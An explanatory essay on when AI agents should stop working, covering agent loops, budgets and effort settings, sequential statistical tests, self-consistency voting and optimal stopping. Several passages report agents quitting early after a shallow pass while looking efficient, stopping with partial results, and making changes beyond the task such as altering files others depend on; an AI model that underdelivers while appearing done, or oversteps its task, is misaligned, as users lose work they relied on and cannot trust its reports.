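# When AI Agents Should Stop: Stopping Rules and Proportionate Effort

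## What a stopping decision is

A stopping decision is the choice between doing more work on a task and handing over the result as it stands. Statisticians have developed theories of when a sample is large enough, economists of when to take an offer instead of waiting for a better one, and computer scientists of when a program has computed for long enough. The choice now matters for artificial intelligence because language models increasingly work as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It can call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, read the results and decide what to do next. The loop has no natural length, so something has to end it.

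### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in its developer documentation. The model receives a request and a list of tools. It replies with text, a tool call, or both. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model replies again. The loop ends with the first reply that contains no tool call.

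In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports the result in a sentence. This takes four turns of the loop, and the agent decides whether to stop in each one. After reading the files, it could have described the fault and left the repair to the user. After the tests passed, it could have gone on to tidy the file or write more tests.

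An agent's loop can end before its task is complete. GitHub gives developers one signal when the loop goes idle and a separate, best-effort signal when the model considers the task complete. If the model stops calling tools, it triggers the idle signal whether or not the work is finished.

An agent must decide when to stop three kinds of activity inside the loop. It may draw more samples, by checking further records or by generating several answers to one question and comparing them. Each draw resembles the last, so the agent can use statistics to estimate how much another one will add. It may also search for more evidence, but the next document could be worthless or could overturn everything found so far. Or it may keep thinking about material it already has, in which case only computation can improve the answer. Researchers have proposed stopping rules for all of these activities and for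 mixtures of them. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) lists rules for a single line of reasoning, for procedures that generate answers and then verify them, and for agents that repeatedly refine one another's drafts.

### A million records

Suppose a user gives an agent a file of a million records and asks what share of them is faulty, to within two percentage points. The agent has to read each record it checks, and providers charge for reading and writing by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Say each check costs one cent. If the user accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a larger error, a random sample of about 2,400 records is enough, whatever the true share. Checking the sample costs about 24 dollars, while checking the whole file would cost 10,000 dollars. At record 2,400, the agent has what the user asked for and must decide whether to stop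 or keep checking.

For most purposes the agent should stop and report, but it may be worth checking first how it drew its sample. The two-point margin covers only chance variation in a random sample. If the agent took the first 2,400 records of a file sorted from oldest to newest, it has measured the oldest records precisely and learned little about the rest. Checking for this might take a minute and can easily be more useful than reading another ten thousand records. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers a similar task, the testing of language models. After each batch of test results, a program updates its estimate and stops if the estimate is precise enough. The method assumes that the order of the test items carries no information, so the paper advises evaluators to shuffle them, which the testing software does not do by default.

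### Tolerance, budget, effort and rule

Users and developers have several ways to influence where an agent stops, and it is easy to mistake one for another. For the faulty records they might look like this:

| | Question it answers | In the records task |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | How good is good enough? | Within two points, with at most a one-in-twenty chance of a larger error |
| Budget | How much may the agent spend? | At most 50 dollars |
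| Effort setting | How hard should the model work? | Medium |
| Stopping rule | When does the work end? | Compute the margin of error after every batch; stop once it is two points or less, or once the 50 dollars are gone |

Only the stopping rule turns observations into a decision to stop or continue. It usually uses the tolerance and the budget, but neither can replace it. For example, an agent that knows its tolerance but never computes its margin of error will not notice when the margin falls within the tolerance.

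A budget sets the most an agent should use on a task, but it is a poor guide to how much the task needs. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left. In the worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens inspects a body of code for security problems, writes its findings and finishes after 19,000. It did not need to keep looking just because it had 81,000 left. Anthropic also warns that if the budget is too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a programming job of several hours, the model may decline the job, cut it down drastically or stop early with a partial result. The countdown is only advice to the model, but a separate hard limit on output cuts a reply off wherever it happens to be.

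The effort setting, which typically runs from low to maximum, shifts how much work the model does. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that it governs how thorough and how certain the model must be before it treats a task as done. Unlike a numerical tolerance, the setting has no units, so no level means "two percentage points". It also doesn't cap token use. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A higher setting doesn't guarantee that the extra work is useful, since *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at high effort did more work than necessary on tasks they already solved at lower effort.

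Stopping rules are sometimes called budgets, which is confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* states that "Retrieval budgets are stopping rules for search". Under its rule, the model should begin with one broad search and search again only under certain conditions, for instance if a required date is missing or if the user asked for a complete list. It should not search again to polish its phrasing. Despite the name, this budget sets no overall limit on searches, so an agent could follow it perfectly and still spend a lot of money on a question whose answer is hard to find.

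### Who applies the rule

By default, the model decides when to stop, and the loop ends when it replies without a tool call. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, distinguishes this from two other endings, in which someone outside cancels the run or the run reaches a limit on turns or tokens. In those two cases, a person or the harness ends the work, whether or not the model had more to do.

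Limits in the harness are dependable but crude. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run after the agent had read the files but before it had changed anything. Even a hard spending cap can be slightly exceeded. Anthropic's harness checks spending after each reply arrives, so the reply that exceeds the cap still completes, and the user pays for it. Without any cap, Anthropic notes, a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can keep an agent running for a long time.

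The harness can also apply a rule that depends on the state of the work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of an agent that must raise a web page's score on a quality test to 90 or above and stop after five tries. The score of 90 is a standard, and the five tries are a budget. Whenever the agent attempts to stop, a second model checks whether the page has met the standard and, if not, sends the agent back to work, so the agent no longer decides what is good enough. This works well for a test score, which a program can read, but for an essay or a design the second model has to make much the same judgement the agent would have made.

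A user can instead write the rule into the request. This takes little effort and is flexible, but it relies on the model to follow the rule, and *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that a rule in the prompt was not enough to make search agents stop based on the evidence. For the million records, it is probably best if the user sets the tolerance, a few lines of code in the harness compute the margin of error and end the sampling, and the model handles what the code cannot, such as deciding whether an odd-looking record counts as faulty.

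### What the tolerance says about value

A tolerance, unlike a budget or an effort setting, describes what the result is worth to the user. How much the agent can learn from it depends on how that worth changes with precision.

Suppose first that an estimate has no value until it meets the tolerance, and full value once it does. A contract might require an estimate to within two points, with the agreed chance of a miss, and pay the same fee for any report that qualifies. Record 2,401 and every record after it are then worth nothing, so checking them would be a waste even at a thousandth of a cent each.

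Now suppose that value keeps rising as the error shrinks. Quality engineers often model the loss from a miss as L = k(y − m)², where m is the correct value, y the value delivered, and k a constant that converts squared error into money. This loss doesn't jump when the error passes two percentage points. A miss of 1.9 points costs about four fifths as much as a miss of 2.1, and a miss of one point costs a quarter as much as a miss of two. A user with this kind of loss who asks for "two percentage points" has picked a round number near where they guess extra precision stops being worth what it costs. The guess can be wrong, and if checks turn out to cost a hundredth of what the user imagined, the user would probably have wanted more of them.

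The value of precision may also depend on the decision an estimate informs. Suppose a user will reject a file if more than 10 percent of it is faulty. A margin of error wider than two points is good enough when the estimate is 30 percent, but the margin needs to be narrower when the estimate is 10.5 percent. An agent told only to estimate within two points cannot tell these cases apart.

An agent still shouldn't ignore the tolerance and pursue its own idea of what the user would like. When it knows nothing more, stopping at the stated tolerance is the better default, because the user can always ask for another batch but can't recover the effort already spent. The agent should report the margin along with the estimate, so that a user who chose two points as a rough guess can see what further work might add.

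### Two errors

An agent can go on too long or stop too soon. Going on too long wastes money and time. An agent that checks the whole file wastes 9,976 dollars and the time taken by 997,600 needless checks. Because agents act as well as think, extra work can also have side effects. An agent that keeps trying to improve a finished program may alter files that other people depend on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to let the model continue with safe work inside the task, but to have it stop before actions that are destructive or costly, affect external systems, or expand the task.

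Continuing can even make the answer worse. In teaching material on the effort setting, Anthropic says a model may be using too much effort if it reaches a correct answer, keeps checking it and then rejects it. OpenAI similarly warns that higher effort can lead GPT-5.5 to search needlessly or produce worse output when a task has weak stopping criteria.

An agent that stops too soon can give a wrong or partial answer. After 100 records its margin of error could be almost ten points, yet a figure from that sample would look just as tidy in a report as one from 2,400. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on the first explanation that looked defensible and wrote their reports after one shallow pass. An external loop then prevented them from finishing. In one run, it kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of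 the baseline, the result the agent was trying to beat. However, more searching doesn't guarantee a better result. Another run continued past the point where the agent would have stopped and still ended with the baseline as its answer.

A premature stop is harder to notice than overspending, which appears on the bill. It may leave no trace unless someone checks the work, and a user who delegated the task to save time may well not check. Counting tokens alone will therefore make an agent that quits early look efficient. Under OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, fewer calls count as an improvement only when the final answer still meets the required standard.

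The same model can stop too early on some tasks and do too much on others. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. On small programming changes, it may also run broader tests than the change requires. OpenAI suggests one piece of prompt text to make the model persist and another to limit its testing. A general instruction to do more, or to do less, would improve one habit and worsen the other. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a controller to correct both kinds of error in a search agent. The controller ends the search after several unhelpful results in a row, and requires one more step when the agent tries to answer while useful evidence remains.

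### Calibrated effort and calibrated confidence

Effort calibration is how closely the work a model does on each task matches the work the task needs. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, uses the idea informally when he advises developers to "calibrate effort to the task". *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) proposes a measure of it for agents that answer questions from a collection of 800 documents. The best agents matched human searchers in accuracy but relied on brute force and persisted in unproductive loops, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

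The word "calibration" has an older use, for stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews that literature. A model's confidence is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the probability it states matches the fraction of its answers that are correct. For example, four in five of the answers it rates at 80 percent should be right. An agent that checks all million records and says it is certain of the share may be well calibrated in this sense, even though it checked far more records than it needed to. An agent might also stop at the right record and then claim more certainty than its sample supports.

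The two are connected whenever an agent stops because it is "confident enough", since such a rule can be no better than the confidence it relies on. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. With the million records, the agent can avoid this problem by calculating the margin of error from the sample, but few of the tasks people give agents offer such a good substitute for the agent's own confidence.

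## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

In a tolerance such as "within two points, with at most a one-in-twenty chance of a larger error", the two points are the margin of error, which is half the width of an interval around the estimate, and the one in twenty corresponds to a confidence level of 95 percent. If an agent drew many samples and built an interval from each in the same way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share.

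For a random sample of n records with a true share p of faulty ones, the margin of error m is approximately

m = z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives n = z²p(1 − p)/m²

where z is 1.96 at 95 percent confidence. The product p(1 − p) is largest when half the records are faulty, so p = 0.5 is the worst case. With a margin of 0.02 it gives 2,401 records, the source of the 2,400 in the running example. A margin of one point takes 9,604 records, four times as many, because n depends on the square of the margin. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent and keeping the two points takes 4,147. The size of the file hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

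If about 10 percent of the records are faulty, checking 865 is enough for a two-point margin, and the agent can save 15 of its 24 dollars. The agent can't know this in advance, because the share of faulty records is what the user wants to find out. It can assume the worst case and check 2,401 records, or it can look at the results as they arrive and stop once they show that a smaller sample is enough.

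### What goes wrong with repeated looks

Suppose a contract allows 10 percent of records to be faulty, and an agent tests at the 5 percent level whether a file departs from that figure. If it tests once, at the end, it should raise a false alarm on one in twenty of the files with exactly 10 percent faulty. If it tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first alarm, the false-alarm rate is about 14 percent. With ten tests it is about 19 percent. Each test is another chance of an odd result, and the agent stops before later records can correct it. An agent that kept testing forever would eventually raise an alarm on every file.

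An agent that knows how many times it will check its results can use a stricter significance level at each check. With five checks, a level of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5 percent. Medical researchers use this kind of correction in clinical trials, where they plan the interim checks in advance, but agents often have no such plan.

Watching the margin of error is less dangerous than watching for an alarm, because the margin depends mainly on how many records the agent has checked. It can still fail early in the sample. Suppose 10 percent of the file is faulty and the agent computes the margin after every ten records. There is a 35 percent chance that the first ten records are all sound. The estimated share of faulty records is then zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, and the agent stops and reports a perfect file. Batches of a hundred would almost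 eliminate the problem in this example, but a rule that doesn't depend on choosing the right batch size would be better.

### Wald's test

While working on military quality control in the Second World War, Columbia University statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses using data that arrive one at a time. After each observation, the test computes how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and it stops when this ratio is high or low enough.

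Suppose an agent relies on a search tool that is either sound, with 90 percent of its results useful, or failing, with 60 percent useful. The agent will accept a 5 percent chance of each kind of mistake. After each result, it updates the likelihood ratio of "failing" to "sound". A useless result is four times as likely from a failing tool (0.4) as from a sound one (0.1), so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A useful result multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Under Wald's limits, the agent declares the tool failing when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and sound when it falls to the inverse, 1/19.

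The agent can stop after three useless results in a row, which give a ratio of 64. Two give 16, which isn't quite enough. It can also stop after eight useful results in a row, which bring the ratio down to 0.039, below the limit of 0.053. Seven give 0.059, just above the limit. A mixed record takes longer. After one useless result, the agent needs 11 useful ones in a row before it can call the tool sound.

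The agent can check the ratio after every result because the limits already allow for repeated checks. Any sequence of results that ends with a ratio of 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable with a failing tool as with a sound one. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 with a failing tool, so they add up to at most 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, with a sound tool, however often the agent checks.

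By Wald's approximation, the test needs an average of about 12 results if the tool is sound and 9 if it is failing, while a fixed-size test with similar error rates needs about 20. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average in either case.

The calculation depends on the two hypotheses being roughly right. A tool with 77 percent useful results is neither sound nor failing as defined here, and the verdict would be about equally likely to go either way. The calculation also treats results as independent. If an agent gets three useless results from one badly worded query, the query may be at fault, and it makes sense to try another before giving up on the tool. A fixed rule, such as quitting after five useless results in a row, has the same weakness and also ignores how often a sound tool fails.

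### Intervals that allow for looking

In the faulty-records example, the user wants an estimate rather than a choice between two hypotheses. Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins gave a stopping rule for this case in 1965. It uses the sample-size formula but replaces the unknown p(1 − p) with its estimate from the data so far, plus a small correction of 1/n. The agent stops as soon as n is at least (z²/m²) times that sum.

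The correction keeps the agent from stopping too early, the problem described above. If every record so far is sound, the estimated variance is zero, but the correction keeps the agent going until record 98. If 10 percent of the file's records are faulty, the chance of seeing no faulty record by then is about 1 in 30,000. Such a file would typically take about 875 records, ten more than if the agent had known the share from the start. Chow and Robbins proved that, as the margin shrinks, the interval's coverage approaches the stated confidence level and the average sample size approaches the one an agent that knew the share would choose. For a given margin, the coverage may differ slightly from the stated level.

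Their guarantee applies only if the agent stops because the interval is narrow enough, not because the estimate looks alarming or the user liked an interim figure. Confidence sequences, which Robbins and Donald Darling introduced in 1967, cover those cases. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that *all* of them contain the true share, so the agent can stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build one is to run a test like Wald's against every possible share and keep the shares that no test has ruled out.

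This freedom requires a larger sample. A standard confidence sequence that assumes the worst-case variance and is tuned to be narrowest near the sample size needed takes about 5,800 records to reach a two-point margin, compared with 2,401 for an interval computed only once. The agent would reach its 50-dollar budget first. For the million records, the Chow and Robbins rule is probably the better choice, since the harness can ensure that sampling stops only because of the interval's width. A confidence sequence is worth the extra records when nobody can say beforehand what will make the agent stop.

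### Whether a Bayesian may ignore the stopping rule

All these repairs assume that the reason for stopping affects what the data show. Many Bayesian statisticians deny this. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and updates it with the data to get a posterior.

Suppose two agents test the same tool, and each gets nine useful results and three useless ones, in the same order, with a useless one last. The first agent had planned to make 12 calls, and the second had planned to stop at the third useless result. A tool no better than a coin toss would do at least this well 7.3 percent of the time under the first plan and 3.3 percent under the second, because the plan changes which other results could have occurred. At the 5 percent level, only the second agent may conclude that the tool beats a coin toss, although both saw the same results. Bayesians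 find this absurd because the posterior depends only on the prior and on how probable the observed results are under each hypothesis, and the plan affects neither.

Critics reply that a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule can be led to a foregone conclusion. Suppose someone wants to reject a file with exactly 10 percent faulty records, and keeps sampling until the 95 percent interval excludes 10 percent. With a flat prior, which treats all shares as equally likely, the Bayesian interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, so they will succeed if they sample for long enough. Bayesians answer that a flat prior gives zero probability to a share of exactly 10 percent. If that value is a real possibility, the prior should give it some probability, and this strategy then rarely works. Starting from even odds, the chance of ever reaching 19 to 1 against a true hypothesis is at most 1 in 19.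 This is Wald's limit again, and with even prior odds his test for the search tool stops exactly when the posterior probability reaches 95 percent.

Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what an error rate should be averaged over. If the prior correctly describes the files an agent will meet, 95 percent of the agent's 95 percent intervals will contain the true value, whatever rule ended the sampling. A frequentist wants that figure to hold for each possible file, including those unlikely under the prior. The Bayesian guarantee is good enough for an agent whose prior comes from hundreds of similar files. It is much less useful if the prior is a default setting that nobody has compared with real data. In that case, it makes sense to simulate the whole procedure and count how often the intervals miss the true value.

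### Stopping an evaluation by precision

Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute takes a Bayesian approach in *Knowing When to Stop*. The paper's testing program stops when the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrower than a set width.

Pilditch tried it in nine settings, combining three types of score (right or wrong, a grade on a scale, and a continuous number) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 trials, with ten attempts at each of about 200 test items. The program ran every trial but recorded when it would have stopped, so the early and full scores came from the same run. Stopping at a 97 percent interval five points wide would have removed between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. The early scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most, just inside the margin of 2.5.

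Continuous scores saved the most, 95 percent on average, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail. The savings on right-or-wrong scores, between 59 and 84 percent, are harder to explain, because the simple formula requires about 1,900 independent answers, nearly the whole run, for a model that gets half its answers right. Two features of the method may account for the difference. First, a model tends to answer the same question the same way each time, so repeated attempts at a fixed set of questions vary less than independent draws would. Second, the program can stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still too wide, in which case the user gets less precision than they asked for. Either way, the savings depend on having planned ten attempts per item, and Pilditch expects smaller savings when fewer attempts are planned.

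Precision can be misleading when successes are rare. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts has a 37 percent chance of failing all of its first hundred attempts, and the estimate would then look precise. When estimated performance is below 1 percent, the program therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. Performance was not low enough to trigger this adjustment in any of the nine settings, but Pilditch examined it separately.

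In a simulation, the program's intervals were also too narrow. Its 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and found nearly the same gap with another Bayesian model, so early stopping may not be the cause. Still, a user who needs 94 percent coverage can't assume the program's intervals provide it.

### Sampling until the answers agree

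An agent can apply the same ideas to its own answers. In a technique called self-consistency, a model answers a question several times and the program around it returns the most common answer. The program usually draws a fixed number of samples, such as 40, even if the first ten are identical.

*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) proposes sampling a model's answers until the posterior probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one passes a threshold. With only two possible answers, this is Wald's test again, and sampling stops when one answer is far enough ahead. At a threshold of 95 percent, the required lead is two if the model gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time, four if it does so 70 percent of the time, and 15 if it does so 55 percent of the time. Knowing how concentrated a model's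 answers tend to be can therefore save a lot of sampling, and the method estimates this from earlier questions.

With many possible answers, the exact calculation becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues track only the count of the leading answer, the count of the runner-up and the combined count of all the others. They prove that this simplification loses no efficiency as the threshold approaches certainty, provided the set of answer probabilities is known, even if which answer has which probability is not. In a simulation where the most likely answer had a probability of 50 percent and the second most likely 20 percent, their rule needed about 12 samples at the 95 percent threshold. An earlier rule that uses no prior information needed 25, but it exceeded the required accuracy by more, finding the most likely answer 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.4 percent for theirs.

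The gains were smaller in a more realistic test, which used stored answers to everyday reasoning questions and a prior learned from other questions. For the model Qwen-2.5-72B at the 99 percent threshold, the rule drew 6.2 samples on average, compared with 8.0 for the earlier rule. At the 95 percent threshold it stopped after a single sample, because the model's first answer was its most common one about 95 percent of the time.

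### Agreement is not correctness

In that test, at the 99 percent threshold, the earlier rule found Qwen's most common answer on practically every question, but that answer was correct 87.6 percent of the time. More sampling could not have closed this gap, because repeated samples measure which answer the model tends to give, just as repeated readings from a miscalibrated scale measure what it tends to show.

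Drawing more samples can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and a certain wrong answer half the time. A vote over a hundred samples will almost never be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Choosing the best number of samples for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single sample. A stopping rule based on agreement among samples achieved almost none of that gain, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always drawing 64 samples.

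In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. Agreement among samples predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples on GPQA Diamond agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but agreed with itself less, so its agreement was more informative. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but a stopping rule is most useful on questions that are hard for the model, and those are the questions where samples can agree on a wrong answer.

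Agreement among samples is better evidence that an answer is correct when wrong answers tend to differ from each other. If a sum has one right answer and thousands of possible wrong ones, independent errors will rarely match. Agreement is poor evidence when something leads every sample to the same mistake, such as a popular misconception or an ambiguous question.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes agreement a worse signal

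Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training probably makes agreement a less reliable sign of correctness, although the most direct evidence comes from small models, and other stages of training can have a larger effect.

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) offers a mechanism by which training can make agreement among samples a misleading guide to accuracy. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart, and the answer is A for 70 percent of them and B for the rest. If it answers A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise, its level of agreement matches its majority answer's accuracy, because about 70 percent of samples agree on A and A is right 70 percent of the time. But a single answer is right only 58 percent of the time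 (0.7² + 0.3²). Rewarding single correct answers pushes the model towards always answering A, which raises that figure to 70 percent. Agreement then rises to 100 percent, while the majority answer is no more accurate than before. A stopping rule would return A in either case, but after training the agent can no longer use disagreement among samples as a sign that A might be wrong.

Fan expresses this as an identity. If q(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, the chance that one sample is correct equals

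½ × Brier score + ½ × Σq(a)²

The Brier score is highest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two samples agree, and it grows as answers concentrate, whether they are right or wrong.

Fan also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of single samples rose from 51.5 to 55.7 percent, while the accuracy of a 16-sample vote fell from 68.0 to 66.8 percent. The drop was only six problems and could be chance, but the vote clearly didn't improve as the answers became more alike. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that a model gave fewer different answers overall during reinforcement learning, and fewer still on questions it had not yet solved, where variety would have been most useful. *Decoupling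 Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that GRPO raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its overconfidence worse, though a model's confidence doesn't necessarily reflect how much its samples agree.

Other kinds of training also affect how well agreement matches accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured agreement in models from several families. When models answered directly, agreement matched accuracy well before any training to follow instructions, but afterwards the models were typically overconfident. In one family where they could compare successive stages, training on example answers did little harm. The overconfidence appeared with training on pairs of better and worse answers, a different method from rewarding verified answers. They also found underconfidence.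 When untuned models reasoned step by step through school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right even when the majority was slim, so a rule that waited for strong agreement would have stopped too late.

The best evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always narrows a model's answers comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the original variety in their outputs. A version that first imitated the reasoning of two other models lost 62 percent of that variety during the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning later restored a little. The paper doesn't settle whether agreement remains a good signal, because it reports how varied the outputs were and how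 often the most common answer was right, but not whether answers with more agreement were right more often.

Reasoning may also make errors coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with their reasoning mode on and off, so training was the same in both conditions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Yet the share of problems on which most samples failed dropped from 37 to 14 percent on average. An agent that reasons will therefore meet fewer misleading majorities, but they will look more convincing. Giving more weight to confident samples did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

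An agent can learn more from repeated samples by varying how it presents the question. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO raised a model's agreement with itself on repeated, identical prompts from 65 to 94 percent, but raised its consistency across different presentations of the same problems only from 57 to 73 percent. An agent that stopped after several matching answers to one prompt would miss much of this inconsistency. For a doubtful record in the million-record file, the agent should therefore present the record in a different form before trusting a unanimous verdict, and a person should check a few of the unanimous verdicts.

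## Stopping when another sample is not worth its cost

An agent that estimates a share uses every record it checks, but one that writes several drafts of a program or a slogan usually keeps only the best. Another draft is therefore useful only if it beats the best so far. Optimal stopping, a branch of mathematics that economists also use to study job search and shopping, covers choices like whether to write another draft.

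Suppose each draft costs c and has a quality X, measured in the same units as the cost. The qualities are independent draws from a distribution the agent knows, and the agent can go back to any earlier draft. If it stops after n drafts and the best has quality m, its payoff is m − cn. It can't recover the cn it has already spent, so it only has to compare m with the best quality it can expect if it continues, minus the cost of any further drafts.

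### The reservation value

One more draw improves on m by max(X − m, 0), which is zero if the new draft is worse. The expected improvement shrinks as m rises, and at one quality, z, it exactly equals the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

Economists call z the reservation value. The agent should keep drawing until its best result is at least z.

This equation compares stopping with a single further draw, although the agent could take several. Backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back, shows that looking one draw ahead is enough. With one draw left, the agent should take it if m is below z. With two left and m below z, it should also draw, since it can always take one and stop. If m is at or above z, the agent won't want the last draw whatever the next one brings, so it is deciding about only one draw, which isn't worth its cost. The same argument works for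 any number of draws, so z doesn't depend on how many remain.

In a simple example, draft quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each draft costs 0.02. A new draft beats a threshold z with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from another draft is therefore (1 − z)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.02 when z = 0.8. The agent should stop at the first draft of quality 0.8 or higher. One draft in five is that good, so the agent needs five drafts on average, which cost 0.10. The accepted draft has an average quality of 0.9, for a net value of 0.80. The net value equals z because z is the smallest guaranteed payoff the agent would accept instead of searching.

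An agent that must fix the number of draws in advance does worse. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), and the net value after subtracting the cost of the draws is highest at six draws, at about 0.74. The adaptive agent gets better drafts from fewer draws on average because it draws again only when it has not yet found a good enough draft. A fifth of its runs end after one draw, and about a tenth take more than ten.

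With a fixed plan, all six drafts can run at the same time, while the adaptive agent has to wait for each result. By drawing in batches, an agent can keep most of the benefit of adapting without much of the delay. With batches of three, the reservation value and the net value are both about 0.785, and the search takes about two rounds instead of five.

### Pandora's box

Agents often have to choose between different sources, such as a cheap model and an expensive one. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this version of the problem. In it, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of rewards, and may keep only one reward. Weitzman proved that she should compute a reservation value for each box separately, open the boxes from the highest value down, and stop when her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every closed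 box.

The best option to try first can be the one that costs more and is worse on average. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is much better on average, but the company should try omega first. Without the interest and development times that Weitzman includes, the reservation value is 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. If the company starts with alpha, it will want to try omega whether alpha saves 100 or 55, so it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of finding 240 and not having to spend 15 on alpha. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

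A reservation value depends only on how often a box yields something better than z, and by how much. Outcomes below z don't affect it, because the searcher can always open something else. In the draft example, if qualities ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, with the same average of 0.5, z would fall from 0.8 to 0.51. An agent with one reliable way of writing a draft and one erratic way should often try the erratic one first, provided it can recognize a good result. If all the sources might contain the same thing, such as a missing document, Weitzman's rule is to start with the source with the highest chance of success per dollar.

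In the Pandora's box problem, a searcher must open a box before taking what is in it, but an agent can hand over a program without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that allowing the searcher to take an unopened box can change both the order of search and when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives language models a simple task of this kind, in which one box holds a prize. The model can either commit to a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor. With two boxes and a factor of 0.9, checking is worthwhile until the model is 90 percent sure which box holds the prize. The paper applies the same threshold to any number of boxes, but with three or more the model should sometimes commit when it is slightly less sure, because one check may not reveal where the prize is. Even small models could reason about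 this trade-off, but in two more realistic tasks models struggled to weigh such trade-offs without help.

### The secretary problem

The best-known stopping rule comes from a different problem, in which an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and succeeds only by hiring the best one. The employer learns only how each applicant ranks against the earlier ones and must accept or reject each immediately. The employer should reject the first 37 percent (1/e) and then take the first applicant who beats all the earlier ones. This finds the best applicant about 37 percent of the time, whether there are a hundred applicants or a hundred million.

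The 37 percent rule is a poor guide for an agent choosing among its own drafts. With 32 drafts, the agent would have to throw away the first 12. If the best draft were among them, no later one would beat it, and the agent would end up with the last draft, however bad. The rule makes sense only because the employer can't call anyone back. The employer also sees no scores, pays nothing for interviews and gets no credit for the second-best applicant. An agent usually has a score, uses compute on each draft and can do well with a draft that is nearly the best. If only the last assumption changes, so that the employer's payoff is the quality of the person hired, and applicants' qualities range evenly from 0 to 1, the employer should reject only about the first ten of a hundred applicants instead of the first 37.

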